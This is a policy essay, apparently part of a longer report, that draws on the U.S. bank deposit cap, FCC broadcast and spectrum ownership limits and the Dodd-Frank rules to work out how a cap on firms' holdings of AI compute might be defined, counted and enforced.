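Whether the proposal was reasonable depends on what the cap is for. If it is meant to keep savers from having too few places to put their money, money market funds belong in the total because they are a real alternative. Sheila Bair, who ran the federal deposit insurer, thought the cap was there to protect the insurance fund. On that view, only the deposits that the fund insures should count. The calculation may also have been inconsistent, because it added other firms' money market funds to the total but left Bank of America's own holding at $584 billion. If such funds count toward the total, any that the bank runs should count toward its share.

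The bank failed to get the cap changed, mostly because it was alone in trying. Wells Fargo, which held 4.6% of deposits, opposed any change, and the head of the American Bankers Association said that basically no one was interested. Brian Gardner, a policy analyst at an investment bank, thought Congress would pay attention only once the cap stopped four, five or six banks from growing.

The total can also change without a lobbying campaign. In January 2021 Nielsen began to count homes that get television only over the internet, and its national figure rose from 107 million households to 121 million. Scherer calculated that Atlanta's share rose from 2.12% to 2.19%, while some other markets' shares fell. A private company's change in method had therefore moved owners closer to the federal cap or further from it, even if they hadn't bought or sold a station.

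### Sidecars

The television cap counts every station in which an owner has what the FCC calls a cognizable interest. The agency's attribution rules are meant to cover anyone with a realistic chance of influencing what a station broadcasts or how it is run. Shares are easy to count, but broadcasters found that they could get most of the benefits of a station without owning shares in it.

When an ownership rule forbids a large broadcaster to buy a station it wants, a separate company, called a sidecar, may buy the licence instead, often with a loan that the broadcaster guarantees. The sidecar owns the licence on paper, but the broadcaster supplies staff and programmes, sells the advertising, and may hold an option to buy the station if the rules change.

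Two kinds of contract between stations matter most here. Under a joint sales agreement, one station sells some or all of another's advertising time. The selling station usually hires the sales staff and sets the prices, as the FCC explained in its 2014 rule on these agreements. Under a shared services agreement, one station provides another with technical, administrative or programming support.

The 2014 rule counted a station towards the total of any competitor in the same market that sold more than 15% of the station's weekly advertising time. According to an FCC guide, the rule was meant to stop owners from evading the ownership limits. Congress twice gave stations more time to end their existing agreements, the second time until September 2025. The FCC repealed the rule long before that deadline, as its *2014 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2018) records, on the ground that joint sales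 saved money and helped stations serve smaller markets. That is probably true of many of the agreements, but it doesn't address whether one company was controlling two stations. The FCC has required stations to publish shared services agreements since 2018 but has never counted them towards anyone's total.

All of that concerned stations in the same market. Scherer found a bigger gap in the national cap. The FCC had never written a rule for a company that runs someone else's station in a city where it owns none. It had dealt with some of these arrangements in merger reviews and tacitly allowed others.

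### Enforcement against Sinclair and Nexstar

The FCC did object to Sinclair's attempt to buy Tribune. Sinclair had offered to sell some stations to bring the deal within the limits, but the FCC questioned the plan because some of the buyers had connections to Sinclair (MediaPost, *FCC Hits Sinclair With Record $48 Million Fine, Including Sponsorship ID Violations*). Tribune ended the deal in 2018 and then sold itself to Nexstar.

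In May 2020 Sinclair agreed to pay $48 million, a record for a broadcaster. The payment covered three separate investigations, though people often cite it as the price of using sidecars. According to Multichannel News' *FCC Releases $48 Million Sinclair Consent Decree*, $13 million of it was for failing to tell viewers who had sponsored certain programmes, the only violation Sinclair admitted. The failed Tribune merger cost Sinclair more, because it paid Nexstar another $60 million and gave up a station in Kentucky to settle the lawsuit over the merger, as the Los Angeles Times' *FCC slaps Sinclair Broadcast with a record $48-million fine for ‘unacceptable’ conduct* (2020) reported.

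Nexstar's own case was a clearer test of who counts as one owner. In December 2020, its partner Mission Broadcasting bought WPIX, a station in New York, the country's largest market. The FCC's staff had approved the purchase, and Nexstar ran the station. By Scherer's figures, WPIX took Nexstar's reach to 44%, even with the UHF discount.

In March 2024 the FCC decided that Nexstar really controlled WPIX. Communications Daily (2024) reported that this was the first time the FCC had proposed a fine for breaking the national cap. TV Technology's *FCC Fines Nexstar, Mission Broadcasting for Station Ownership Violations in WPIX Investigation* lists the proposed fines as $1,224,790 for Nexstar and $612,395 for Mission. These were small for companies of this size, and the order to undo the arrangement was the heavier penalty. Either Mission had to sell WPIX to an independent buyer, or Nexstar had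 to buy it and give up enough other stations to get back under the 39% cap.

The FCC reached its conclusion on two grounds. The first was control in practice, meaning who made the station's decisions. The second was the equity-debt-plus rule, under which an investor counts as an owner if it holds more than 33% of a station company's combined equity and debt and also either supplies the station's programmes or has another station in the market. Nexstar had guaranteed Mission's main loans, and the two companies' debts were secured on each other's assets. Lerman Senter's *FCC Issues $1.8 Million Penalty Against Nexstar and Mission; Orders Station Divestiture* explains that the FCC treated this as enough to count WPIX towards Nexstar, whoever made the decisions.

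Nexstar called the penalty unlawful. It argued that the FCC was trying to overturn its own 2020 approval, which it had given after seeing the terms of the contracts, as Communications Daily's *Nexstar* (2024) reported. The complaint seems fair about the loan guarantees, at least if they were in the file all along, but it is weaker about control. A regulator can read a contract before a deal closes, but it has to watch the station afterwards to find out who runs it. New York was not the only case. Within weeks the FCC was considering a second plan for Nexstar to operate a Mission station, WADL in Detroit, in a market where the cap kept Nexstar from owning one.

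### DISH's partners and leased spectrum

Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless tried something similar in an FCC spectrum auction that ended in January 2015. They won licences with bids of about $13.3 billion, and each claimed the 25% discount that the FCC gave to very small businesses. The discounts were worth about $3.3 billion in total. DISH, a satellite television company with billions of dollars in annual revenue, had put up most of the money and held an 85% interest in each.

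This dispute was over a discount rather than a cap, but the FCC had to answer the same question of who controlled each bidder. It used the test from a 1963 case, *Intermountain Microwave*, under which control depends on who has free use of the equipment, controls daily operations, makes policy decisions, hires and fires, pays the bills and receives the profits. The FCC found that DISH controlled both bidders, counted DISH's revenue as theirs, and refused the discount.

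In *SNR Wireless LicenseCo v. FCC* (2017), the D.C. Circuit agreed with the FCC that DISH controlled the companies, but sent the case back because the FCC had not given them fair notice that it would refuse them a chance to renegotiate their contracts with DISH and try again. After they got that chance, the FCC still found that DISH was in control, and the court upheld the decision in 2022. The dispute took seven years. A compute law could avoid part of such a delay by stating in advance which contract terms make one firm the controller of another's chips, and whether firms may revise contracts that contain them.

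The 45 MHz spectrum cap dealt with management contracts better than the television cap did. It counted a licence towards a manager's total if the manager could decide what services to offer, on what terms or at what price, so a company could not avoid the cap by running a network under a partner's licence.

Leases raise a different problem, because the licence holder really does own the licence and the tenant really does use the spectrum. Under the FCC's current rules for assessing mobile spectrum holdings, leased spectrum counts towards both parties' holdings if the lease lasts more than a year, or if a series of shorter leases adds up to more than a year.

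### Units of compute

The drafter of a compute cap first has to choose what to count. Chips are a poor unit, though the most obvious one. A cap of 100,000 chips would treat old and new chips alike, so every firm would replace its old ones. What the industry counts as one chip can also change. Nvidia's recent processors join two pieces of silicon in one package, and in March 2025 the company's chief executive said it would start to count each piece as a separate processor. Under a law that used the industry's definition, a firm's count could have doubled with no change in its hardware.

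Converting everything into H100-equivalents solves this, provided the law specifies which chip property to use. Nvidia's published specifications for three of its chips produce quite different conversion rates depending on the property.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth | Power | H100-equivalents by operations | H100-equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 × 10^15 | 3.35 TB/s | 700 W | 1 | 1 |
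| H20 | 0.15 × 10^15 | 4.0 TB/s | 400 W | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| B200 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 8.0 TB/s | 1,000 W | 2.3 | 2.4 |

Operations per second usually limit the training of a large model. When a model writes an answer, the limit is often memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can read the model from its memory. A firm with 100,000 H20s therefore has the equivalent of 15,000 H100s for training and about 119,000 for writing answers.

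Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the US government restricted chip exports mainly by operations per second. It cut the chip's operations per second but kept its memory fast. In April 2025 the government extended its licence requirement to the H20 and to other chips with the same memory bandwidth. A cap that measured only operations would encourage a firm to fill its data centres with similar chips, which would barely count towards the cap. One defence is to convert each chip by operations and by memory bandwidth, then use the higher result, which would put the H20 at 1.2.

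Megawatts are an attractive measure because outsiders can check them, since a large data centre has a grid connection, cooling equipment and usually a planning file. But power is only loosely tied to computing. By the figures in the table, 100 MW would run about 143,000 H100s or 100,000 B200s, and the B200s would perform 1.6 times as many operations in total. A cap in megawatts would therefore allow more computing with every new generation of chips. Power use would work better as a cross-check, to find a firm that uses far more power than its reported chips need.

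Under a share cap, the total must be defined as carefully as in the Bank of America episode. A firm near the limit would want it to include gaming cards in people's homes, ageing university clusters and every chip in China. There may be a case for including some of these, but to be consistent, anything counted in the total must also count in each firm's holding.

### Training and inference

Some people would count only the chips used to train models and exclude those used for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. The argument is that limiting inference could make service slower or more expensive for customers while doing little about who controls the most advanced models.

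An inference exemption would repeat the problem with the UHF discount, because it would rest on a technical distinction that is already blurred. The same chips can do both training and inference, and a firm can switch them overnight. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer trains it on the ones that succeed. Producing those attempts is inference, so a developer could truthfully report much of its training as exempt inference. The regulator would have to inspect workloads all year round to enforce the exemption, whereas it would need only an inventory to count chips by what they can do.

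The exemption also conflicts with the aim of a cap meant to disperse power, because a firm that runs millions of copies of its model as research agents has a great deal of power from inference alone.

### Owner, operator and tenant

Deciding who counts as the owner of the chips is harder, because large AI data centres rarely have a single owner. A developer called Crusoe built the site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, with investors including the fund manager Blue Owl. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Oracle, the cloud company, would spend about $40 billion on Nvidia chips for the site and lease the computing power to OpenAI. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is instead split through a joint venture. According to Meta's October 2025 announcement, funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture, which holds the buildings and power equipment, and Meta owns the other 20% and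 leases the campus.

| What the law counts | Abilene | Hyperion |
|---|---|---|
| Megawatts, towards the owner of the building | Crusoe and its investors | The joint venture, 80% Blue Owl |
| Chips, towards their owner | Oracle | Meta, if it buys its own servers |
| Chips, towards their user | OpenAI | Meta |

A law that counted only what a firm owns would count nothing at Abilene toward OpenAI's total, and a developer could grow without limit by renting. If it counted only use, a cloud company could own most of the country's chips, as long as it rented them out, and could decide which developers got any.

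The FCC's approach to leased spectrum would close both gaps. Suppose a cloud company owns 30 of the 100 units of compute that exist and rents 20 of its units to a developer that owns 5.

| Rule | Cloud company | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Count by ownership | 30 | 5 |
| Count by use | 10 | 25 |
| Count towards both | 30 | 25 |

Under a 25% cap, the cloud company exceeds the limit in the first and third rows, and the developer is at the limit in the second and third. A share cap still works when compute is counted twice, once for its owner and once for its user. There must then be at least four users as well as at least four owners.

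The drawback is that a cloud company renting out 30% of all chips to hundreds of small developers would be over the limit, though it may be the main reason those developers can compete. A drafter who cares mostly about competition might count rented chips only towards the tenant, on condition that the landlord cannot favour its own AI business or cut off a paying customer. If the aim is to disperse power, the chips should count towards the landlord, because it can cut off its tenants. Either way, the law would need to count only rentals above a minimum length, like the FCC's one year, so that a university renting chips for a weekend does not have to file a report.

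Investments also complicate deciding who counts as one owner. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it held roughly 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The equity-debt-plus rule was written for this mix of investment and supply, but a 27% stake alone would fall short of its 33% threshold. The 45 MHz spectrum cap generally counted stakes of 20% or more. Under that threshold, OpenAI's compute would count towards Microsoft, as would the chips in Abilene, which belong to Oracle, one of Microsoft's competitors in cloud computing.

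It is better to count all compute towards whoever controls it, and to count in proportion to the stake only for investors who have no control. Under a purely proportional rule, 27% of OpenAI's compute would go in Microsoft's total. That rule gives the wrong result wherever a firm's control differs from its shareholding. At Hyperion, for example, it would count only a fifth of the campus towards Meta, although Meta leases all of it.

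The questions in *Intermountain Microwave* need little change to apply to compute: who decides what runs on the chips, who can cut off the user, who guaranteed the debt, who can buy the site later, and who keeps the profit. Meta, for instance, gave the Hyperion venture a guarantee covering part of the campus's value if Meta leaves early. That resembles Nexstar's support for Mission's loans, but Meta had no cap to avoid and was financing an expensive building in an ordinary way. A compute cap that counted only what firms own outright would miss assets the industry had already arranged like this, even though no firm had set up a sidecar to avoid the cap.

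The regulator can answer such questions only if it has the contracts. Television stations must put their shared services agreements in a public file, with confidential terms blacked out, and must report the substance of any oral ones in writing. Cloud contracts are more sensitive, so a compute law might require firms to file them only with the regulator. The law would also need to cover amendments, since a firm could file a harmless lease and amend it a month later to change who controls the chips.

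## Deciding which growth the cap covers

The deposit cap restricts only growth by acquisition, and that choice has mattered at least as much as the 10% figure. A compute law that copied this restriction would not cover most of the ways AI firms grow.

### How the deposit cap works

The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* imposes the 10% limit on the regulator rather than the bank. The Federal Reserve Board must refuse an interstate purchase if the buyer is already over the limit or would exceed it after the deal. The buyer's total includes all its affiliated insured institutions.

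Since the law only limits what the Board may approve, a bank that grows past 10% doesn't have to pay a fine, sell branches or stop accepting deposits. It just can't buy banks in other states any more. The national limit allows a buyer to hold exactly 10% of deposits, but the state limit in the same section bars one that would hold "30 percent or more".

The Board explained in an order printed in the Federal Reserve's *Legal Developments* (2004) that the exemption let a company exceed 10% through "internal growth and effective competition for deposits", or through purchases entirely within its home state.

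There is a decent argument for exempting organic growth. A bank that attracts depositors has presumably offered them something they wanted, and a hard ceiling would force it to turn customers away. A merger raises the buyer's share without any customer choosing it, and it removes a competitor. That difference matters a lot if the aim is to protect competition, but much less if the aim is to limit economic power, because a bank with 12% of deposits has the same power however it got them.

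### Bank of America's purchases

Bank of America tested the cap more thoroughly than anyone else. The shares below come from the Federal Reserve's orders approving its purchases.

| Purchase | Year of approval | Share before | Share after | Did the cap apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FleetBoston | 2004 | 7.4% | 9.904% | Yes |
| LaSalle | 2007 | 9.01% | 9.88% | Yes |
| Countrywide | 2008 | 10.04% | 10.91% | No |
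| Merrill Lynch | 2008 (completed January 2009) | 10.8% | 11.9% | No |

The FleetBoston deal left the bank about $5 billion below the limit, on national deposits of $5.33 trillion, so the choice of data mattered. Some opponents wanted the Federal Reserve Board to use the FDIC's annual survey of deposits by branch, as it had for earlier mergers. The Board instead used the banks' quarterly financial reports, because they were more recent and followed the legal definition of a deposit more closely. The survey had been good enough when the largest merged bank held 8.1% of national deposits, but the Board wanted better figures for one at 9.9%.

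At the end of 2005 the Board approved Bank of America's purchase of MBNA, a credit card company. CU Times (2006) reported that the purchase would bring the bank's share of national deposits to 9.7%. By June 2007 its share was down to 9.01%. Its deposits had grown by about 16% since the FleetBoston calculation, but the national total had grown by 28%. The lower share left room to buy LaSalle, a Chicago bank with $59.1 billion in deposits. According to the Federal Reserve's *Order Approving the Acquisition of a Bank Holding Company* (2007), the combined share was 9.88%, again just inside the limit.

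By the time Bank of America applied to buy Countrywide in 2008, it held 10.04% of deposits, which put it over the cap. The Board had not approved a purchase that would breach the cap. After buying LaSalle, the bank was close enough to 10% that ordinary deposit growth carried it over the limit.

Still, over the whole period, the bank's share grew because of acquisitions. The four in the table added about 5.3 percentage points, while the share rose by only 4.5 points overall, so without them it would have fallen. This is the best practical defence of a cap that covers only acquisitions, because in banking they were how a large firm gained a larger share of the country. The defence applies to compute only if the same is true there, which a drafter would have to check.

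### The savings-bank gap

The cap applied only when the buyer was acquiring a "bank", and the Bank Holding Company Act's definition of that word excluded institutions with a federal savings bank charter. Bank of America, already over 10%, could therefore buy Countrywide, a mortgage lender whose federal savings bank held $61.7 billion in deposits. The Federal Reserve's *Order Approving the Acquisition of a Savings Association and Other Nonbanking Activities* (2008) explains this in a footnote. Many of the people who wrote to the Board had assumed that the purchase would be illegal.

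Oddly, Countrywide's deposits were not a reason to refuse this purchase, even though savings banks' deposits counted in the national total and Countrywide's would count towards Bank of America's share the next time it tried to buy a bank.

Countrywide had a national bank charter until 12 March 2007, according to the OCC, the federal agency that supervises national banks. Giving up that charter took it outside the cap, though the company and its depositors were the same. Nothing suggests that Countrywide switched to help a future buyer. But had it kept the old charter, the Board would have had to refuse the deal unless it treated Countrywide as a bank in danger of failing.

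After resolving the cap question, the Board still had to weigh the deal's benefits against harms such as "undue concentration of resources". In practice it looked mostly at competition in particular markets. In Fort Worth, the merged bank would on paper hold 76.9% of deposits, because Countrywide had booked about $60.2 billion at an office there with one teller window. Less than $281 million of that belonged to local customers, and the company had moved the rest from Virginia to save on state taxes. The Board sensibly discounted the transferred deposits. But careful analysis of Fort Worth could not settle whether one company should hold 10.91% of the nation's deposits, the issue the cap was meant to address.

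The same gap allowed the acquisition of Merrill Lynch a few months later. Merrill owned a savings bank and an industrial loan company, a type of state-chartered lender that the definition of "bank" also left out. The Federal Reserve's *Order Approving the Acquisition of a Savings Association* (2008) put the combined share at 11.9%. American Banker remarked that some rules had become "very notional".

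In a compute law, the equivalent mistake would be to restrict purchases of "AI developers" or "cloud providers" but not of cryptocurrency miners or property companies that own the same chips. A safer rule would restrict purchases according to what the target holds, including every asset that would count towards the buyer's total after the deal.

### What Dodd-Frank changed

In July 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. Section 623 extended the 10% deposit limit to interstate purchases of any insured depository institution, including savings banks and industrial loan companies. Under that wording, the Board could not ordinarily have approved the Countrywide or Merrill purchases.

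Section 622 added a separate limit on liabilities. The U.S. Code bars a financial company from buying or merging with another company if its liabilities after the deal would exceed 10% of all financial companies' liabilities at the end of the previous year. The limit covers banks, their holding companies, the US operations of large foreign banks and certain other firms that the Federal Reserve supervises.

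"Liabilities" has an unusual definition here:

liabilities = risk-weighted assets − regulatory capital

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets with safer ones counted at less than their full value. Regulatory capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money and similar funds that can absorb losses. Section 622 calculates liabilities by subtracting this capital from risk-weighted assets, so a bank with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $120 billion of capital has $880 billion of liabilities, whatever its balance sheet shows. The formula estimates how much of the bank's risk other people are financing.

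Bank of America's purchase of Merrill shows why deposits alone were a poor measure of size. The deal raised Bank of America's share of deposits by 1.1 percentage points but increased its total assets by half, from $1.8 trillion to $2.7 trillion, because Merrill had financed itself mainly by means other than deposits. A deposit cap could also fail to count a firm that sold its bank just before being acquired, whereas a limit on liabilities would still count the rest of its business.

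The two limits serve somewhat different aims. FSOC (2011), a council of federal financial regulators, described the limit on liabilities as a way to promote financial stability and counter the belief that some firms are "too big to fail". But both limits apply only to acquisitions. Congress did not require any bank to stop growing or to shrink, even though very large banks had just endangered the economy.

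Two later proposals concern the pace of merger reviews. The *Bank Failure Prevention Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would amend the rules on when an application to the Federal Reserve counts as complete. Sanneh (2026) reported in *FDIC proposes faster merger reviews, preemption for state banks* that the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, had in September proposed new timetables. Faster decisions may encourage mergers, but the FDIC cannot change a limit that Congress set by statute.

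### The exception for failing banks

The deposit cap's exception covers banks that have failed or are in danger of failing, and deals that the FDIC assists. Section 622 has a similar exception, which requires the Federal Reserve's written consent, and another for deals that add only a trivial amount to the buyer's liabilities.

JPMorgan Chase used the failing-bank exception to buy First Republic in May 2023. JPMorgan was the country's biggest bank, and according to Fortune (2023) it had been over the 10% cap since at least 2014. Bank of America and Wells Fargo were also over it by that year. The cap therefore stopped JPMorgan from buying a healthy bank in another state. First Republic had about $104 billion in deposits and $229 billion in assets in mid-April, and regulators spent the last weekend of the month looking for a buyer before markets opened on Monday. JPMorgan's chief executive,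 Jamie Dimon, told Fortune, "Our government invited us and others to step up, and we did."

ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported that JPMorgan took on $92 billion in deposits, $173 billion in loans and $30 billion in securities. The FDIC agreed to share losses on some of the loans and estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund $13 billion. It had held a competitive auction and found that JPMorgan's bid would cost the fund least.

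The argument for the exception is that a failing bank has to find a buyer in days, and few banks can absorb one with over $200 billion in assets that quickly. Excluding the largest banks would leave fewer bidders and probably cost the deposit insurance fund more. The sale also added little concentration, since $92 billion was about half a percent of national deposits.

Better Markets (2024), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued the opposite. In January 2023 the acting head of the OCC had warned about the dangers of the largest banks becoming larger and harder to manage, yet his agency approved the First Republic purchase a few months later. The objection is stronger for a series of crises than for one deal. Fortune attributed the three largest banks' growth past 10% partly to their rescues of Washington Mutual, Merrill Lynch and Wachovia in 2008. Not all of those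 deals relied on the failing-bank exception, but together they show how a crisis tends to favour the firms that were already biggest.

A bank that buys a failing one in a weekend emergency keeps its larger share indefinitely. This seems to be the real defect, and Congress could fix it while still allowing rescues. It could let a bank over the limit buy a failing one on condition that it sells an equal amount of deposits within, say, five years. Or it could tell the FDIC to prefer a bidder under the limit unless that would cost the fund more than a stated sum. If the best bid from a smaller bank would have cost $14 billion instead of $13 billion, the public could at least see that keeping JPMorgan from growing would have cost it $1 billion.

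The case for such an exception is weaker for compute. Depositors can empty a bank in a day, but a firm's chips are still there when it runs out of money. A bankruptcy court can keep the firm's data centres running and sell them later, together or to different buyers. There is still some urgency, because customers may need the service to continue and old chips lose value quickly. A law could let a firm over the cap operate a failed rival's chips for a few months without letting it keep them.

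### How AI firms add compute

The biggest technology companies add computing power mostly by building data centres and ordering equipment. The cash-flow statements in their annual reports allow a rough comparison.

| Company and financial year | Spent on property and equipment | Spent on acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2024 | $83.0 billion | $7.1 billion |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | $64.6 billion | $6.0 billion |
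| Alphabet, 2024 | $52.5 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Meta, 2024 | $37.3 billion | $0.3 billion |

Together they spent about $15 on property and equipment for every $1 on acquisitions. Construction budgets have grown since, and Alphabet's spending on property and equipment reached $91.4 billion in 2025.

These figures measure compute only roughly. Amazon's property spending includes warehouses, and its acquisitions figure includes minority investments. A large acquisition also may not bring any AI chips. In the year to June 2024, Microsoft spent more on acquisitions than on property and equipment, mainly because it bought Activision Blizzard, a video game company. In March 2025, Alphabet announced a $32 billion agreement to buy Wiz, a security software company. So the table, if anything, overstates how much computing power these firms acquire by buying other firms.

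AI developers without their own data centres mostly rent computing power. In October 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement for access to up to one million of Google's AI chips. A cap that covers only acquisitions would not have applied, because neither company was buying the other.

Some firms do try to buy capacity. In July 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, agreed to buy Core Scientific, a data-centre company, for about $9 billion in shares. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal that October, but CoreWeave was already a major tenant at the company's sites and remained one. If a regulator had blocked the merger under a cap, CoreWeave could have kept using the same buildings as a tenant.

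An acquisition-only compute cap would therefore rarely bind, perhaps not at all in an ordinary year. Suppose a firm has 8% of all AI compute, and each year the total doubles while the firm triples its holding by building. Its share rises to 12% after one year, passing a 10% cap without needing permission, and to 18% after two. Bank of America's share, by contrast, changed by less than one percentage point between each purchase in the table and the next.

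The cap could still stop two leading developers from merging, or keep the richest firm from buying up its rivals' data centres after a crash. But it would need careful wording. Section 622 covers a buyer that takes "all or substantially all" of another company's assets or gains control of it. A compute law with the same wording might miss a firm that bought a rival's data centres one at a time.

The law should count new compute whether a firm builds, buys or rents it. The argument for exempting growth by building is that it creates new capacity, while a merger only transfers existing capacity. That is true when chips are plentiful, but when chipmakers are sold out, an order for 100,000 chips takes them from other buyers and may affect rivals much as buying a competitor would. The distinction also matters little for a cap meant to disperse power.

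### What happens to a firm at the limit

If a cap covers all growth, the law must specify what a firm that exceeds it has to do. Suppose there are 100 units of compute, one firm has 30, and the cap is 25%. The firm might have passed the cap by building more compute, or because a rival scrapped its chips and the total fell.

| Rule | What the firm must do | When it is back within the cap |
|---|---|---|
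| Ban on further growth | Stay at 30 units | When other firms have 90 units |
| Forced sale | Sell 5 units | At once |
| Compulsory leasing | Rent 5 units to others | At once, if the law counts those units only towards the tenants |

A ban on growth is the mildest of these in a fast-growing industry, because the firm keeps everything it has built and only has to wait for the other firms to grow. They start with 70 units and must reach 90. That takes about seven and a half months if their holdings grow by 50% a year, but just over five years at 5% a year, a pace more like banking's.

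Regulators have some experience of holding a large firm to a fixed size. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, after employees had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The restriction lasted until June 2025. Although it was a penalty for misconduct rather than an ownership cap, it limited the bank's organic growth, and the bank had to turn away some corporate deposits to comply. A compute firm under a similar limit would have to ration its service or raise prices, and either would hurt its customers.

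A ban on growth should apply when the firm places an order. Firms commit to large orders well in advance, and a company with billions of dollars of chips already on the way will have a persuasive case that enforcing the ban would cause it hardship.

A forced sale works faster but can be unfair. If a rival collapses and its chips go out of use, a firm that was under the cap can end up over it without adding any chips. Making that firm sell would punish it for its rival's failure. The buyers with enough money may also be large firms, so the law would have to bar any purchase that would put the buyer over the cap. A forced sale makes more sense when a firm has broken the rules, as the FCC decided Nexstar had done with WPIX.

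Compulsory leasing keeps the chips in use and makes them available to firms that need them, but the owner may still be able to cut those firms off. It also may not help competition if the owner can set a rent that nobody will pay, so the regulator would probably end up setting prices. Leasing could suit a firm that is briefly over the limit and wants an alternative to leaving new chips switched off.

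For compute, a ban on further growth seems to be the best ordinary rule. Forced sale better suits firms that ignore the ban or exceed the cap through a purchase they should never have completed.

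## Keeping the limit current as the total grows

A cap in fixed units becomes tighter whenever the total grows. In 1999, the 45 MHz spectrum cap was a quarter of the roughly 180 MHz it covered. By 2026, the FCC counted 1,123 MHz as usable for mobile service in most of the country, of which 45 MHz is 4%. The FCC had long since replaced the cap with a threshold that rises with the total but doesn't forbid anything.

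### From 45 MHz to no cap

In 1999 the main argument over the cap was between established carriers and newer ones. Gregson's *FCC KEEPS SPECTRUM CAP FOR URBAN MARKETS* reports that CTIA, a trade association for mostly established carriers, had asked the FCC to stop enforcing the cap. Its president, Tom Wheeler, said that under the cap city carriers would lack the spectrum for third-generation (3G) services, so Americans would get them later than Europeans and Asians. PCIA, a rival association for start-up carriers, wanted to keep the cap and pointed to the original cellular companies' large share of customers. Two commissioners said this had persuaded them, and one of them, Michael Powell, added that it had taken "a hard sell".

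The FCC kept the cap at 45 MHz in cities, raised it to 55 MHz in rural areas, and offered waivers to carriers that could show the cap was preventing them from offering new services. It was also planning to release more spectrum for 3G, and said that it might then relax the cap, exempt the new spectrum or leave the rule unchanged.

Those options existed because the cap covered only three named services. A new band would not count towards anyone's 45 MHz unless the FCC added it to the list. The drafter of an absolute cap therefore has to keep both the number and the list of what counts up to date. Adding to the list without raising the number tightens the cap, while leaving new bands off the list lets a firm grow outside it.

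By 2001 the large carriers were complaining mainly about capacity. According to *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap* (Nobel, 2001), Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream were at or near 45 MHz in several markets. A carrier short of spectrum can carry more traffic by building more transmitters, each serving a smaller area, but this may cost more than buying another licence. The argument was sound but applied to few carriers. The FCC found a carrier at the cap in only four instances across the 50 largest metropolitan areas, and in seven across a sample of 80 rural areas. It also thought a carrier needed less than 45 MHz to operate at an efficient size.

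The FCC raised the limit to 55 MHz everywhere anyway, in case demand grew faster than expected before the cap ended. A smaller increase might have been useless, because carriers rarely sold spectrum in pieces smaller than 10 MHz. A company with 40 MHz could already add 5 MHz under the old cap, but it might have found nobody selling so little. AI chips also arrive in large orders, so a compute cap would have to rise in steps big enough for a firm to use.

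The Bush administration wanted the FCC to go further and asked in October 2001 for "complete and immediate repeal" of the cap, Gregson reported in *Bush administration calls for spectrum cap repeal*. Nancy Victory, the Commerce Department official responsible for telecommunications, argued that competition was vigorous, that the government had other ways to stop harmful mergers, and that keeping the cap could hurt consumers. The industry especially welcomed the support because it had just lost its chance at a large block of new spectrum for 3G.

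A higher cap doesn't create any spectrum, although Wheeler called the FCC's decision a "down payment on overcoming the current spectrum shortage". It can help carriers put idle licences to use, and the FCC found an average of roughly 40 MHz of licensed but unused spectrum in each of the 50 largest metropolitan areas. Once carriers had bought that, one company could expand its holdings only by taking spectrum that another might have used.

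Smaller carriers and the Consumer Federation of America feared a wave of mergers without the cap. Other supporters liked that it let the FCC decide on licence transfers quickly. In the year to August 2001, the agency's staff had handled transfers of about 1,305 licences under the cap, the overwhelming majority within 90 days. The FCC accepted that case-by-case review could require more detailed applications, which small businesses would find hardest to prepare. But it argued that the cap could also hurt small carriers by keeping larger ones from investing in them.

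The commission voted 3–1 on 8 November 2001 to raise the cap to 55 MHz and then end it. The increase took effect the following February, and the cap ended on 1 January 2003. Michael Copps, who voted against, wrote in his *Press Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps* (2001) that almost every leader in the wireless industry had told him the cap had helped the industry succeed. He also wrote that repealing it required a comprehensive finding of need. The administration was impatient with even the 14-month delay before the cap ended, and Victory (2001) called the decision "long overdue" in her *Statement of Assistant Secretary Nancy J. Victory*.

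The FCC repealed the cap mainly because carriers now competed with one another. It also expected large new bands within about two years, and said this made a looser limit less risky in the meantime. If growth in total spectrum had been the only problem, the FCC could have kept the ban and changed the limit from 45 MHz to 25% of usable spectrum.

### The spectrum screen

The FCC used the transition to consider guidelines for reviewing deals one at a time, and promised not to bring back a bright-line rule. By 2004 it had a spectrum screen, a level of holdings that triggers closer review of a deal but doesn't bar it. It set the first screen at 70 MHz, a little over a third of the spectrum then available, when it reviewed Cingular's purchase of AT&T Wireless. It has raised the level repeatedly as new bands have come into use.

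| Year | Screen in most of the country |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 70 MHz |
| 2007 | 95 MHz |
| 2008 | 95 to 145 MHz, depending on which new bands were available locally |
| 2019 | about 240 MHz |
| 2026 | 385 MHz |

The FCC sets the screen at about a third of the spectrum that is "suitable" and "available" for mobile service in an area. Spectrum is suitable if equipment exists for it, the rules allow mobile service on it, and no other use gets in the way. It is available if the FCC is fairly certain that it will meet those conditions soon. In Alaska, Hawaii and the US territories, where carriers cannot use two of the newer bands, the total is 743 MHz and the screen is 250 MHz. A limit set as a share of the total can therefore vary by place as well as over time.

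The FCC had loosened the limit in two ways. It raised the share from a quarter to a third, and it no longer forbade carriers to exceed that share. The old cap had guaranteed room for a fourth carrier, but under the screen three carriers could divide nearly all the spectrum without triggering a closer look.

Adding up megahertz also ignores the differences between frequencies. Signals below 1 GHz travel further and pass through walls better than higher-frequency signals, so a carrier with plenty of low-frequency spectrum can cover the countryside with fewer transmitters. In 2014 the FCC began to look more closely at any purchase that would leave a carrier with about a third or more of the spectrum below 1 GHz. If the buyer already has that much, the public benefits of the purchase must clearly outweigh the harms.

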